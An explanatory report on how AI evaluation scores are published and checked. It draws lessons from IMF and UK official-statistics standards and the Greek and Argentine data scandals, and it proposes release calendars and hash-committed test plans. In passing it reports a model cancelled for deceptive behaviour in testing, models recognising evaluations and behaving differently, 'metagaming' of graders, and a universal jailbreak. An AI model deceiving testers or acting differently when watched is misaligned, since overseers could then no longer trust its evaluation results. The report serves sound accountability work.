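# Disclosure standards and verification for published AI evaluation results

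## How AI evaluation results are published and what there is to check

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The companies that build models run such tests and publish some of the results, and research groups, government institutes and the organisations that maintain the tests publish results too. An evaluation result is a score or finding together with whatever its publisher says about how it was produced. People use these results to decide which models to release, buy or restrict, but mostly have to take them on trust. Governments have faced a similar problem with economic statistics, and many subscribe to voluntary rules about when and how they publish them. Such rules could perhaps help with AI scores too, but how much would depend on what goes into a score and which parts of it an outsider can check.

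### A question set, a model and a score

A benchmark is a fixed, reusable test. GPQA Diamond, a typical one, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. A tester writes a short program that gives the model each question, asks for one letter and calculates the share of answers that match the key. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% for Astra and 94.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of fewer than three answers.

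A model that gets 87 of 100 questions right might be no better than one that gets 83. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI testing bodies, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. That is the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the exercise with similar questions.

Many evaluations are less structured than a multiple-choice test. Some give the model a computer and a long task. In others, experts spend hours trying to get past its safeguards, or testers look for lying and other unwanted behaviour.

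### Configuration and elicitation

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. One reason is the configuration, meaning the model version, prompts, tools, reasoning settings and safeguards used in the run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different wording of the instruction. Their default temperature, which controls how random the answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. These differences mattered little on such a simple test. One open model, gpt-oss, averaged between 74% and 80% across the variants, a spread that chance alone could produce with 198 questions.

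The program around a model, called a harness or scaffold, matters much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. The scaffold then determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

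The widest gap in these sources comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
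|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every cell is a true score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In the standard harness, the reasoning setting changes the score by 45 points, and more reasoning does not always raise it, since "none" beats "low". In the adapter, the setting changes the score by about three points.

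Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting the best performance a model is capable of. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much it can affect a score. Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, the company's staff read through its attempts and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the staff kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

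ARC Prize defends its plain harness on the grounds that a common interface makes comparisons between companies fair, and it now reports both set-ups, with labels. Weak elicitation makes a product look worse than it is on a puzzle benchmark, but in a safety test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, it makes the model look safer than it is. Reporting templates such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) address this problem for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that many developers give some basic information about elicitation, though readers may need more to judge whether a result approximates the model's true ability.

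### Who publishes results, and what rests on them

Developers publish evaluation results mainly in launch posts, which are also advertisements, and in system cards, which report on a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards hold more technical detail, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that they can offer little explanation of how the developer reached its results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that Astra's system card did not even give the number of items in one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks.

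Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, publish their own reports, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and benchmark operators such as ARC Prize. But two of these parties rarely report on the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 public results on 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores diverged by more than 5%. That threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some of the divergence will be noise.

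Evaluation results affect which models companies release and in what form. OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its own scheme for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. It launched a version that refuses advanced requests such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. It later scrapped a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model showed more deception than earlier ones in internal testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. High leaderboard rankings also help companies win customers and hire researchers, and investors read the scores too.

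### Disclosure, verification and enforcement

People who ask for "transparency" about evaluations often conflate disclosure, verification and enforcement. Disclosure means the publisher states something, verification means someone else checks it, and enforcement means there are consequences if it is false.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows that accurate disclosure may not prevent a misleading comparison. In its launch post, OpenAI set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote explaining that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. Sol's figure came from the standard one. A careful reader could have worked out that the two scores were not comparable, but few did. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the comparison spread, including through the launch coverage of Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web. ARC Prize verified the results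 by running Astra in both harnesses and publishing every score.

Often nobody can make that check. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.5 in 2026, the AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a technique for getting past the model's safeguards across the board, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI stated that it had fixed the problem and that the launch configuration had held up in its own outside testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not run the tests that would have confirmed this. The fix may well have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence.

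Scores on simple benchmarks take little effort to verify. For each developer, Epoch AI took the best model it had also tested itself and compared the developer's GPQA Diamond score with its own, using a statistical test to see whether the difference exceeded noise. It reports that the developers' scores match independent runs. This suggests that these published scores are accurate, but the comparison doesn't cover runs that developers chose not to publish.

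NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it. In the autumn of 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, points out that independent findings may not lead to any investigation when a company has no clear channel for receiving them.

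### Five claims behind a published result

A bare percentage in a launch post carries five claims, whether or not the publisher spells them out:

1. Publication: the result came out by the rules the publisher had announced.
2. Computation: the number came from the procedure the publisher describes.
3. Identity: the tested model is the released one.
4. Completeness: the publisher left out nothing unfavourable.
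5. Validity: the score shows what readers take it to show.

Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

OpenAI published its Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with five metrics changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through Internet Archive snapshots. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The reported score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on a set of very hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and has since returned to 87.8%. OpenAI said that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the figures and that the fixes gave its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and an engineer at Snorkel AI, which does benchmark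 research, told Forlini that such shifts are normal because settings are still changing in the last days before a launch. The motive may therefore have been innocent, but readers who noted a figure that afternoon had no announced schedule or revision rule to judge it by.

Companies can also be selective about when they disclose information. OpenAI funded the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI and the benchmark's maker had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the release.

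**Computation.** A run can go wrong without anyone noticing. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned error messages, which a scoring program may count as wrong answers, and that others cut replies short. In one case the reasoning setting never reached the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A tester in that position could unknowingly publish three scores with false labels. Outsiders would struggle to catch the mistake, since 96.5% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the limit on reply length. On 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details on average and the developers supplied none.

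Published scores sometimes come from a different model or configuration than the one released. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version of its Llama 4 model instead of the one it released. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Smaller mismatches are common, and developers admit to some of them. OpenAI notes under the tables in its Astra post that its test environment may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use. For a while the same post listed a score of 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking test, from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It now lists 5.5%.

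**Completeness.** LeCun's account also bears on completeness, because a team that picks the best model for each benchmark leaves the other scores unpublished. Picking the best setting is a milder form of the same thing. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The draft post that it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, while the live post gives 99.9%, the figure for the "high" setting. The difference is trivial and OpenAI states its rule openly, but readers can see the omitted scores only in ARC Prize's full table.

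It remains uncertain how common selective reporting is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of it by comparing benchmarks on which a leading lab had publicly reported at least one score with benchmarks on which none had. Models might be expected to look stronger on the first group, which the labs had chosen to report. The analysis found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically. This counts against large-scale distortion, but the method is crude because a single public score is enough to put a benchmark in the first group. In addition, no analysis of public scores can detect a bad result that stayed private.

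**Validity.** A reader can misinterpret a correct score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that earlier exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the result, so it built a version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39%. The newer set may be harder, but a reader who took the 100% as a measure of skill on new vulnerabilities would have been badly misled.

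METR (2026) corrected a misreading of its best-known figure, the "time horizon", which refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Many people took this to be how long the model could work alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

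Four approaches aim to make such claims better supported. A dissemination standard is a set of rules for when and how publishers release their figures, and with what documentation, regardless of the results. Third-party evaluation is testing by an organisation that neither built the model nor answers to its developer. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims against its non-public records and a stated standard. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a testing body is competent and impartial.

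## How dissemination standards for official statistics work

When Mexico fell into a financial crisis in 1994, investors were unsure how much foreign currency the country still held. Such uncertainty can deepen a crisis and help it spread, according to *The Rules of the Game* (de Las Casas, 2016), a background paper for the evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to countries in trouble and monitors its members' economies. Members already had a legal duty to send it certain figures, but after the Mexican crisis the committee that steers IMF policy asked for a standard for the data countries publish to everyone. The IMF consulted statistical agencies around the world, and in March 1996 its Executive Board approved the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS), which was voluntary for members.

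### Three tiers

The standards now have three tiers (IMF, 2023). The Enhanced General Data Dissemination System (e-GDDS) is for countries still building up their statistics. The SDDS is for countries that borrow, or might want to borrow, on international capital markets. SDDS Plus is for countries whose financial sectors are large enough to affect the whole financial system. It adds nine categories of data to the SDDS list, and countries have five years after joining to meet the extra requirements in full.

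Most of this structure grew out of crises. After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF expanded the SDDS with a detailed template on reserves and a separate category for external debt, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evolution of Data Activities at the IMF*. SDDS Plus followed in 2012, after the global financial crisis exposed gaps in data on banks and other lenders.

Nearly every country has joined one of the tiers. *Facilitating Data Dissemination* (Austin and O'Hanlon, 2024) counts 190 participants, up from 42 in 1996. Countries have a financial reason to volunteer, since IMF research associates the standards with lower borrowing costs. But the total includes the bottom tier, e-GDDS, which commits countries to little. The IMF only encourages them to publish release calendars and to give everyone the figures at once. At the end of 2022, 73 of the 112 e-GDDS participants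 were publishing their data through the standard web page.

### What an SDDS subscriber must do

Subscribers take on duties in four "dimensions": data, public access, integrity and quality. The rules are in the IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996), which the Board last amended in 2022.

The data rules list the figures a country must publish, how often and how soon. Consumer prices must come out monthly, within a month of the month they describe. GDP must come out quarterly, within a quarter, and total foreign reserves monthly, within a week. A country can skip figures for markets it does not have. It can also publish two categories of its choice less often or later than the rules require, but these cannot include reserves or external debt.

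The IMF, not the subscribing country, wrote the list of data that subscribers should publish, so anyone can see the gap if a country stops publishing consumer prices. AI evaluations have no such list, so readers have nothing to check a launch post against when a developer leaves out a benchmark.

Under the access rules, each subscriber releases its figures to everyone at the same time and publishes an advance release calendar covering the current month and at least the next three. A government that wanted to hold back a bad inflation figure until after next month's election would have to miss or move a date it had already announced.

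The integrity rules make subscribers disclose how the statistics office and the rest of government behave towards each other. A subscriber must publish:

- the terms and conditions under which it produces official statistics, including its confidentiality rules
- who inside government sees the figures before release
- which comments on a release come from ministers
- information about revisions, and advance notice of major changes in method

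These duties only require disclosure. A country whose finance minister sees the inflation figure a day early complies with the SDDS as long as it discloses the early access.

The standards treat quality in much the same way. Subscribers publish documentation on their methods and sources, along with component figures and reconciliations with related data, so that readers can check, for instance, whether a total matches its parts. The IMF encourages subscribers to use internationally accepted methods but does not require it, though they must disclose any departure from those methods. The legal text describes quality as "difficult to judge" and relies on "monitorable proxies", information that helps users form their own view.

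To join, a country sends the IMF its release calendar, a draft of its data page, and metadata that document how it compiles and publishes each figure. IMF staff point out what needs to change. Subscription starts on the day the metadata appear on the Dissemination Standards Bulletin Board, the IMF's public website for the standards. Every January after that, the country must either correct its metadata or certify that they are still accurate.

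### The UK Code of Practice

The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics addresses similar issues for the departments and agencies that produce official statistics. Standard 3 of the current edition covers publication. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, sets it out in eleven short rules, most of them stricter than their SDDS counterparts.

| | SDDS | UK Code |
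|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Current month and at least the next three | 12 months, with an exact date and time four weeks ahead where possible |
| Time of release | The same for everyone | Usually 9.30am on a weekday, unless the regulator agrees to another time |
| Moving a date | Punctuality counts from the last date announced | The chief statistician must agree, and the producer must promptly explain why |
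| Early access for officials | Disclose it | Limit it, and keep a list of who sees unfinished figures |
| Ministers' comments | Identify them | Keep them out of the statistical release |
| Revisions | Give information about them | Publish them as soon as possible under a published policy, with their nature and scale |

The biggest difference between official statistics and AI evaluation results is who decides what is published and when. A minister who wants a figure released a week later needs the agreement of the department's chief statistician, who can refuse. The chief statistician also controls what happens when a department wants to drop a series. Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Publishing official statistics and National Statistics* (2018, updated March 2026), producers should make such decisions openly and involve users, and the department's head of statistics should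 authorise the final step. An AI developer can stop reporting an unfavourable benchmark without asking anyone's permission or disclosing that it has done so.

The regulator can also embarrass a department. Releases carry a label showing the status of the statistics, and a producer that loses accreditation for a series must tell readers. The UK Statistics Authority publishes reports of breaches, and the regulator can comment publicly when a department mishandles its figures.

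Countries vary widely in whether they let people see official statistics before publication. *Prerelease access to official statistics is not consistent with professional ethics* reports that officials in the United States, Germany, France, Canada and the UK see some figures before the public does. The Nordic countries allow no early access, while Italy refuses it to the government but grants it to the press. Defenders of early access argue that ministers need time to prepare a response, especially to news that could frighten markets. The paper argues that early access gives politicians a last chance to change or bury a figure, and that even if they never do, statisticians may soften a result that their superiors will see first. It recommends abolishing the practice. It also claims that informal early access is common even where the rules forbid it, but acknowledges that its evidence for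 this is anecdotal.

A ban on early access would probably not work for AI results, because executives need to see the safety tests before deciding on a launch. A rule on who may alter a result once executives have seen it, modelled on the chief statistician's control, would be easier to apply to AI results.

### What the IMF checks

Much of the monitoring under the SDDS is automatic. Each subscriber keeps its latest figures on a web page in a standard format, and IMF staff compare when a new figure first appears there with the last date in the country's calendar. The IMF's *Quarterly Update on the Special Data Dissemination Standard* (2010) reports that subscribers were on time with 92.6% of consumer price figures and 84.6% of central government finance figures in the last quarter of 2009. A country that postpones a figure and updates its calendar can still count as on time if the new date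 is within the standard's time limit.

This kind of monitoring seems to affect behaviour. In the third quarter of 2000, when it began, agencies met 73% of their release dates for quarterly data. A year later they met about 90%, according to an IMF report to the United Nations. The figure stayed close to 90% for the rest of the decade. The report attributed the improvement to agencies' growing experience of organising their work around release dates. There is no comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened without monitoring.

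The IMF responds to breaches slowly. If a subscriber stops publishing a monthly figure, staff first spend up to three months trying to resolve the problem with the official who coordinates the country's participation. They then start a formal procedure that escalates at three-month intervals from that official to the country's representative on the IMF's Board and then to its governor at the IMF, typically a finance minister or central bank head. If all of this fails, after as much as a year, the IMF posts a public note on the bulletin board. After another twelve months, the matter goes to the Board, which can end the subscription. Since 2022 staff have also been able to suspend the procedure for up to three years in emergencies such as wars and pandemics, as long as they post a note about it.

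The headline compliance figures therefore look better than the punctuality figures. A country stays officially in observance until the note is posted, so all 66 subscribers were in observance at the end of 2009, even though about one in ten monthly figures had come out late.

None of these checks tests whether the figures are accurate. Under the legal text, subscribers are responsible for the accuracy of both the metadata and the statistics that the metadata describe. In a footnote to its quarterly updates, the IMF explained that the integrity and quality elements are "on a self-disclosure basis" and that users should make their own judgments. According to the Hellenic Statistical Authority, Greece's statistics office, certifying the metadata meets the integrity requirement in the annual observance reports, and making information on methods available meets the quality requirement.

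De Las Casas considers it legally possible for a country to be in full observance, and for the IMF to report it as such, while its data are faulty. He thinks this damages the credibility of the whole initiative. In May 2015 the bulletin board rated about 1,440 of some 1,450 data categories across all subscribers as compliant and one as failing. A reader could easily mistake these ratings for an assessment of the data's accuracy.

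The IMF does look at data quality elsewhere. Its staff grade each country's data during regular economic reviews, and they used to assess national statistics in depth for countries that asked. Even then, according to de Las Casas, the IMF could evaluate a country's documentation but lacked the resources to analyse the data's accuracy. The in-depth assessments took so much time and money that the IMF had suspended them by 2016.

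### Greece

Greece subscribed to the SDDS and was among the 66 countries in observance at the end of 2009. Ten weeks earlier, its government had disclosed that its 2008 deficit was about 50 percent larger than previously reported.

EU countries report their deficits and debts to the European Commission twice a year, under a legal duty separate from the SDDS. In April 2009 Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0% of GDP, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, validated and published that number. On 21 October, shortly after an election, Greece revised its 2008 figure to 7.7% and its expected 2009 deficit from 3.7% to 12.5%.

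The jump to 12.5% is much larger, but it is weaker evidence of false statistics. The 3.7% was a plan for a year that had not ended, and the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributes the change partly to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year. The change from 5.0% to 7.7% was for a year that had already ended. The Commission found that Greece had submitted incorrect data and broken accounting rules. According to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010), the Commission's report also refers to "deliberate misreporting" by the Greek authorities.

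The correction came from the Greek authorities themselves, who sent the new numbers after a change of government. It did not come from the SDDS or, to any real extent, from Eurostat. Eurostat then declined to validate the numbers because they had arrived late and it doubted their quality, and the Commission investigated.

Eurostat had been suspicious of Greece's figures for years. In 2004 it published a report showing that Greece had misreported earlier figures on 11 issues. Between then and 2009 it made ten visits to examine the data and published five formal reservations about them. An in-depth IMF review of Greek statistics, including government finance, came out in October 2003 but did not prevent the later problems with the data.

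The European rules had legal force and inspectors, which the SDDS lacks, but the wrong figure still passed in April 2009. The Commission attributes this to a system that assumed good faith. The regulation made no provision for fraud, and Eurostat had no audit powers, so it could question the statistics office but could not check the records of the ministries and other bodies that supplied the data. The Greek statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry, and officials sometimes passed on figures by phone with no written record. Even an honest methodology summary could not have revealed most of this, because the faults were in the records and institutions behind the method.

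### Argentina

Argentina's case lasted much longer, and outsiders noticed the problem first. Argentine economists began publishing their own inflation estimates in 2007 because they did not believe the official index (MercoPress, 2012). The government had a financial motive to keep that index low, because lower official inflation reduced its payments on some of its bonds.

Argentina's official inflation rate for December 2011 was 9.5%. Throughout 2011 and 2012, the official rate was less than half the rate in an alternative index that averaged the estimates of nine private firms, according to MercoPress (2013). Members of Congress published that average because the firms risked heavy penalties if they released their numbers themselves. The government had already fined researchers, and economists who questioned its data faced fines of 500,000 pesos, about $115,000 at the time. The statistics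 agency's technical director responded that the independent researchers' methods were not good enough to measure inflation accurately. Their estimates may well have been rougher than a proper national survey, but it is hard to see how that could explain such a large gap every month for two years.

These economists could check the official figure because they could collect prices themselves. Outsiders can do something similar with a public benchmark and a released model, as Epoch AI did when it reran GPQA Diamond, but not with a test that exists only inside the company.

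The published methodology did not help. The International Labour Organization publishes descriptions of how countries compile their price indices. In May 2011 the International Statistical Institute (2011), an association of statisticians, wrote to the organisation urging it to change its description of the Argentine index, which implies that the description no longer matched what the agency was doing. The SDDS relies on the same kind of documentation, which the subscriber writes and certifies.

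Argentina remained in good standing under the SDDS for the first four years of the dispute. As late as June 2011, all 68 subscribers were officially in observance. In July 2011 the IMF posted a notice about Argentina on its bulletin board, and by September 67 of the 68 were in observance, according to the IMF's *Quarterly Update on the Special Data Dissemination Standard* (2011). The update does not give the reason. If the notice concerned the price index, the IMF flagged the problem under the SDDS four years after private economists had.

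The IMF's real leverage came from its Articles of Agreement, the treaty that binds every member. Article VIII obliges countries to provide data to the IMF, and a 2004 decision made clear that countries breach this duty by providing inaccurate data as well as by failing to provide it. The penalties escalate from a statement of concern to censure, loss of access to IMF loans, suspension of voting rights and expulsion. The Board took up Argentina's price and GDP figures under Article VIII in IMF (2011)|July 2011, the same month as the notice.

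The IMF asked Argentina for specific remedies in February 2012 and found too little progress that September. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina for breaching its obligations under the Articles of Agreement. Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reported that the IMF had never censured a member before. The censure statement does not mention the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS).

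Even this took a long time to have an effect. The regular economic review in which IMF staff would normally raise data problems was 62 months overdue by January 2013. The Board gave Argentina until the end of September 2013 to fix both sets of figures, and in December it noted that the country still had not adopted the measures. The Board did not welcome a revised GDP series and a new consumer price index until August 2016, under a new government, as Central Banking's *IMF praises Argentina’s new statistical rigour* reported. Economists had begun publishing their own inflation figures nine years earlier.

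## The case for release calendars and revision policies

The SDDS did little to expose the flaws in Argentina's inflation figures because it included no check of their accuracy. But people who distrust AI scores rarely accuse developers of inventing them. They complain that a developer ran a test several ways and reported the best result, or changed a published score without saying why. The release calendars and revision policies that official statisticians use are relevant to both problems.

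Nobody seems to have proposed that AI developers adopt a standard modelled on the SDDS or the UK Code, so the case for one is an inference from how those standards work. Some existing proposals do include parts of such a standard. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, ask evaluators to file their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, and to explain any departures from it in the final report. Other sciences call this preregistration and use it to stop researchers from changing the question after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a model report full credit on one criterion only if the report states whether the developer preregistered its interpretation of the results, publicly or with a credible third party. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that give AI tools to some people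 and not to others, treats researchers' freedom to choose their analysis afterwards as a threat to a trial's conclusions. On revisions, Vincent Sunn Chen, the Snorkel AI engineer whom Forlini interviewed, wants a norm that companies report what changed about a test when they revise its score.

None of this amounts to a release calendar. In the protocol by Carro and colleagues, for example, evaluators decide how and where to communicate their results after analysing them.

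### What a calendar would list

Before US agencies announced release dates in advance, a president could benefit from choosing when the public heard good news, without altering any numbers. Horrigan (2026) recounts in *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?* that Eisenhower announced favourable unemployment figures before the November elections of 1954, 1956 and 1958.

Bank Indonesia's *Advanced Release Calendar (ARC) 2026*, an SDDS calendar, lists the release date and reference period for each figure in a series. One monthly series, for instance, has its December 2025 figure due on 5 January and its January figure due on 2 February. Because the dates are public, anyone can check whether the figures came out on time. Quast (2025), in *Behind Schedule?*, built a monthly index from countries' public observance records and found a notable decline in timely releases since 2017.

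An AI calendar would have to fix the list of tests as well as the dates, since developers have no equivalent of the IMF's list of required figures. An entry might give:

- the model, or a rule for picking it, such as "the version customers get on launch day"
- the test, its version and the number of questions
- the configuration, including the reasoning setting and the harness
- the number of runs and how the developer will combine them
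- the publication date, or a deadline counted from the launch

If a developer lists twelve tests but publishes only ten scores, readers can see that two are missing and ask why.

It is hard to say whether AI companies time the release of their scores the way Eisenhower timed the unemployment figures. Selective reporting is a better reason for a release calendar, partly because its effect is easy to calculate.

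### Reporting the best of five

Suppose a developer has five variants of a model that differ only in their prompts, and each would answer 60% of all possible questions of some type correctly. The developer scores each variant on its own fresh sample of 200 questions.

Chance will spread the scores around the true value, with a standard error (the typical size of that spread) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The average of the five scores will be close to 60%, but the highest will on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 4 points, above the true value. A developer who reports only the best variant will therefore report about 64% on average, and 65% or higher a little more than a third of the time.

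The published score would be accurate only in the sense that the variant did get 64% of its questions right. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 71%, but that calculation assumes the developer picked the variant before seeing the scores. An equally good rival model tested once would score four points lower on average.

The bias grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the size of the test:

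| Variants tried | Average gain from reporting the best, 200 questions | Same, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 2.9 points |

These figures assume that each variant gets different questions. If all five variants take the same 200 questions, their random errors partly overlap and the gain is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the gain falls from 4.0 points to about 2.8. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the best score's advantage may be genuine. A developer can estimate that part by retesting the winner on new questions. In the example above, the retest score would average 60%.

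A calendar removes the bias in one of two ways. The developer can name one variant in advance and report whatever it scores, which will be 60% on average. Or it can announce that it will report all five, so that readers can pool the scores into one test of 1,000 questions, with a standard error of only 1.5 points. The second option adds almost no work, because the developer has already run the tests.

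This bias affects scores that developers publish now. OpenAI reports Astra's maximum score at any reasoning effort, so every score that it picked from several settings includes some of the bias. The effect may be small, because large tests leave little room for luck, but the post doesn't say how many settings OpenAI tried on each test. Developers can also rerun a test until they like the result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers, told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. Forlini suggests that rerunning could explain why Astra's score on a coding test went from 57.7% to 57.9% between versions of the launch post. There is no direct evidence for that, and the difference is trivial, but a calendar that stated the number of runs would have shown whether OpenAI reran the test.

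### Fixing a plan in secret with a hash

A developer may not want rivals to see its test plan before a launch. It can commit to the plan without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes the plan in a file. It adds a long random string, so that nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely plans until one matches.
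2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different string.
3. It publishes the string somewhere that records the date and that the developer cannot edit, such as a preregistration repository.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It publishes the plan along with the results. Anyone can hash the file and check that the two strings match.

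The same method works for a finished result. A developer could publish a hash of its table of scores on Monday and the table itself on Friday, and readers could confirm that the table hadn't changed. The random string matters even more here, because without it a rival who knew that the file contained only a GPQA Diamond score could hash all 199 possible scores to find the match.

A matching SHA-256 hash shows that the file existed when the developer published the hash and has not changed since, because no publicly known method can produce two different files with the same hash.

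*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should handle conflicting information, shows how this works in practice. Before their system produced any output on an outside test, the researchers recorded the system, the baseline commands, the data files, the scoring program and their hypotheses in a file, with hashes. They then ran the test once. They froze their third plan at 01:28 on 8 October 2026. After finding a flaw in how they had measured results on earlier tests, they logged an amendment at 23:02 the same day. They state that by then they had looked only at build statistics and job progress, and had not read any answers or scores from the third test. Readers can use the hashes to check what the plan and the amendment said, but they have to take the researchers' word for what the researchers had looked at.

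The paper prints only the first 16 characters of each hash, which is enough to catch an accidental mix-up but not deliberate cheating. Preparing two different plans whose hashes begin with the same 16 characters would take roughly four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes. A developer with money at stake should publish all 64 characters.

The bigger limitation is that a hash does not rule out other runs by the developer. In the five-variant example, the developer could test all five, write a plan that specifies the best one, publish the plan's hash, and later present the old score as if it had written the plan before the run. It could also publish five hashes in five places, one for each variant, and reveal only the plan that turned out well.

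*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI experiments are so easy to rerun that researchers may be tempted to register a plan after seeing the results. Its template therefore requires them to confirm that they have not started collecting data. The paper accepts that this confirmation guarantees nothing, but argues that it raises the reputational risk of cheating.

A single public ledger would also make cheating harder. The developer would number every hash in it and give a date for revealing the file behind each one, so that outsiders could see when a plan stayed sealed past its date. Anthropic already keeps a ledger of hash commitments for software vulnerabilities that its models have found, and it publishes the details of each vulnerability once the disclosure period has closed. The same format could hold test plans, though a plan that the developer never entered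 would still leave no trace.

The other measure is to commit before the model exists, as in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). The researchers piloted their method on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations each. On 25 March 2026 they registered the final protocol, including a rule for which future models would count. They could not have seen the results because those models had not been released. A developer's commitment would be less convincing because it can experiment on early versions of its own models. It would have to publish its list early in training, and outsiders would have to trust its account of the timing.

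### Revisions and the GPT-6 Astra change log

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful test of how far developers already follow something like a revision policy, because it opens with a change log. The log has six entries, on three dates:

- **9 September.** OpenAI added to its account of how its alignment tests work and what they cannot show. It also rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, and removed a chart from that section "to reduce confusion".
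- **22 September.** It corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration. It added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and that the appendix now gave Astra's results on the new versions.
- **29 September.** It added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents.

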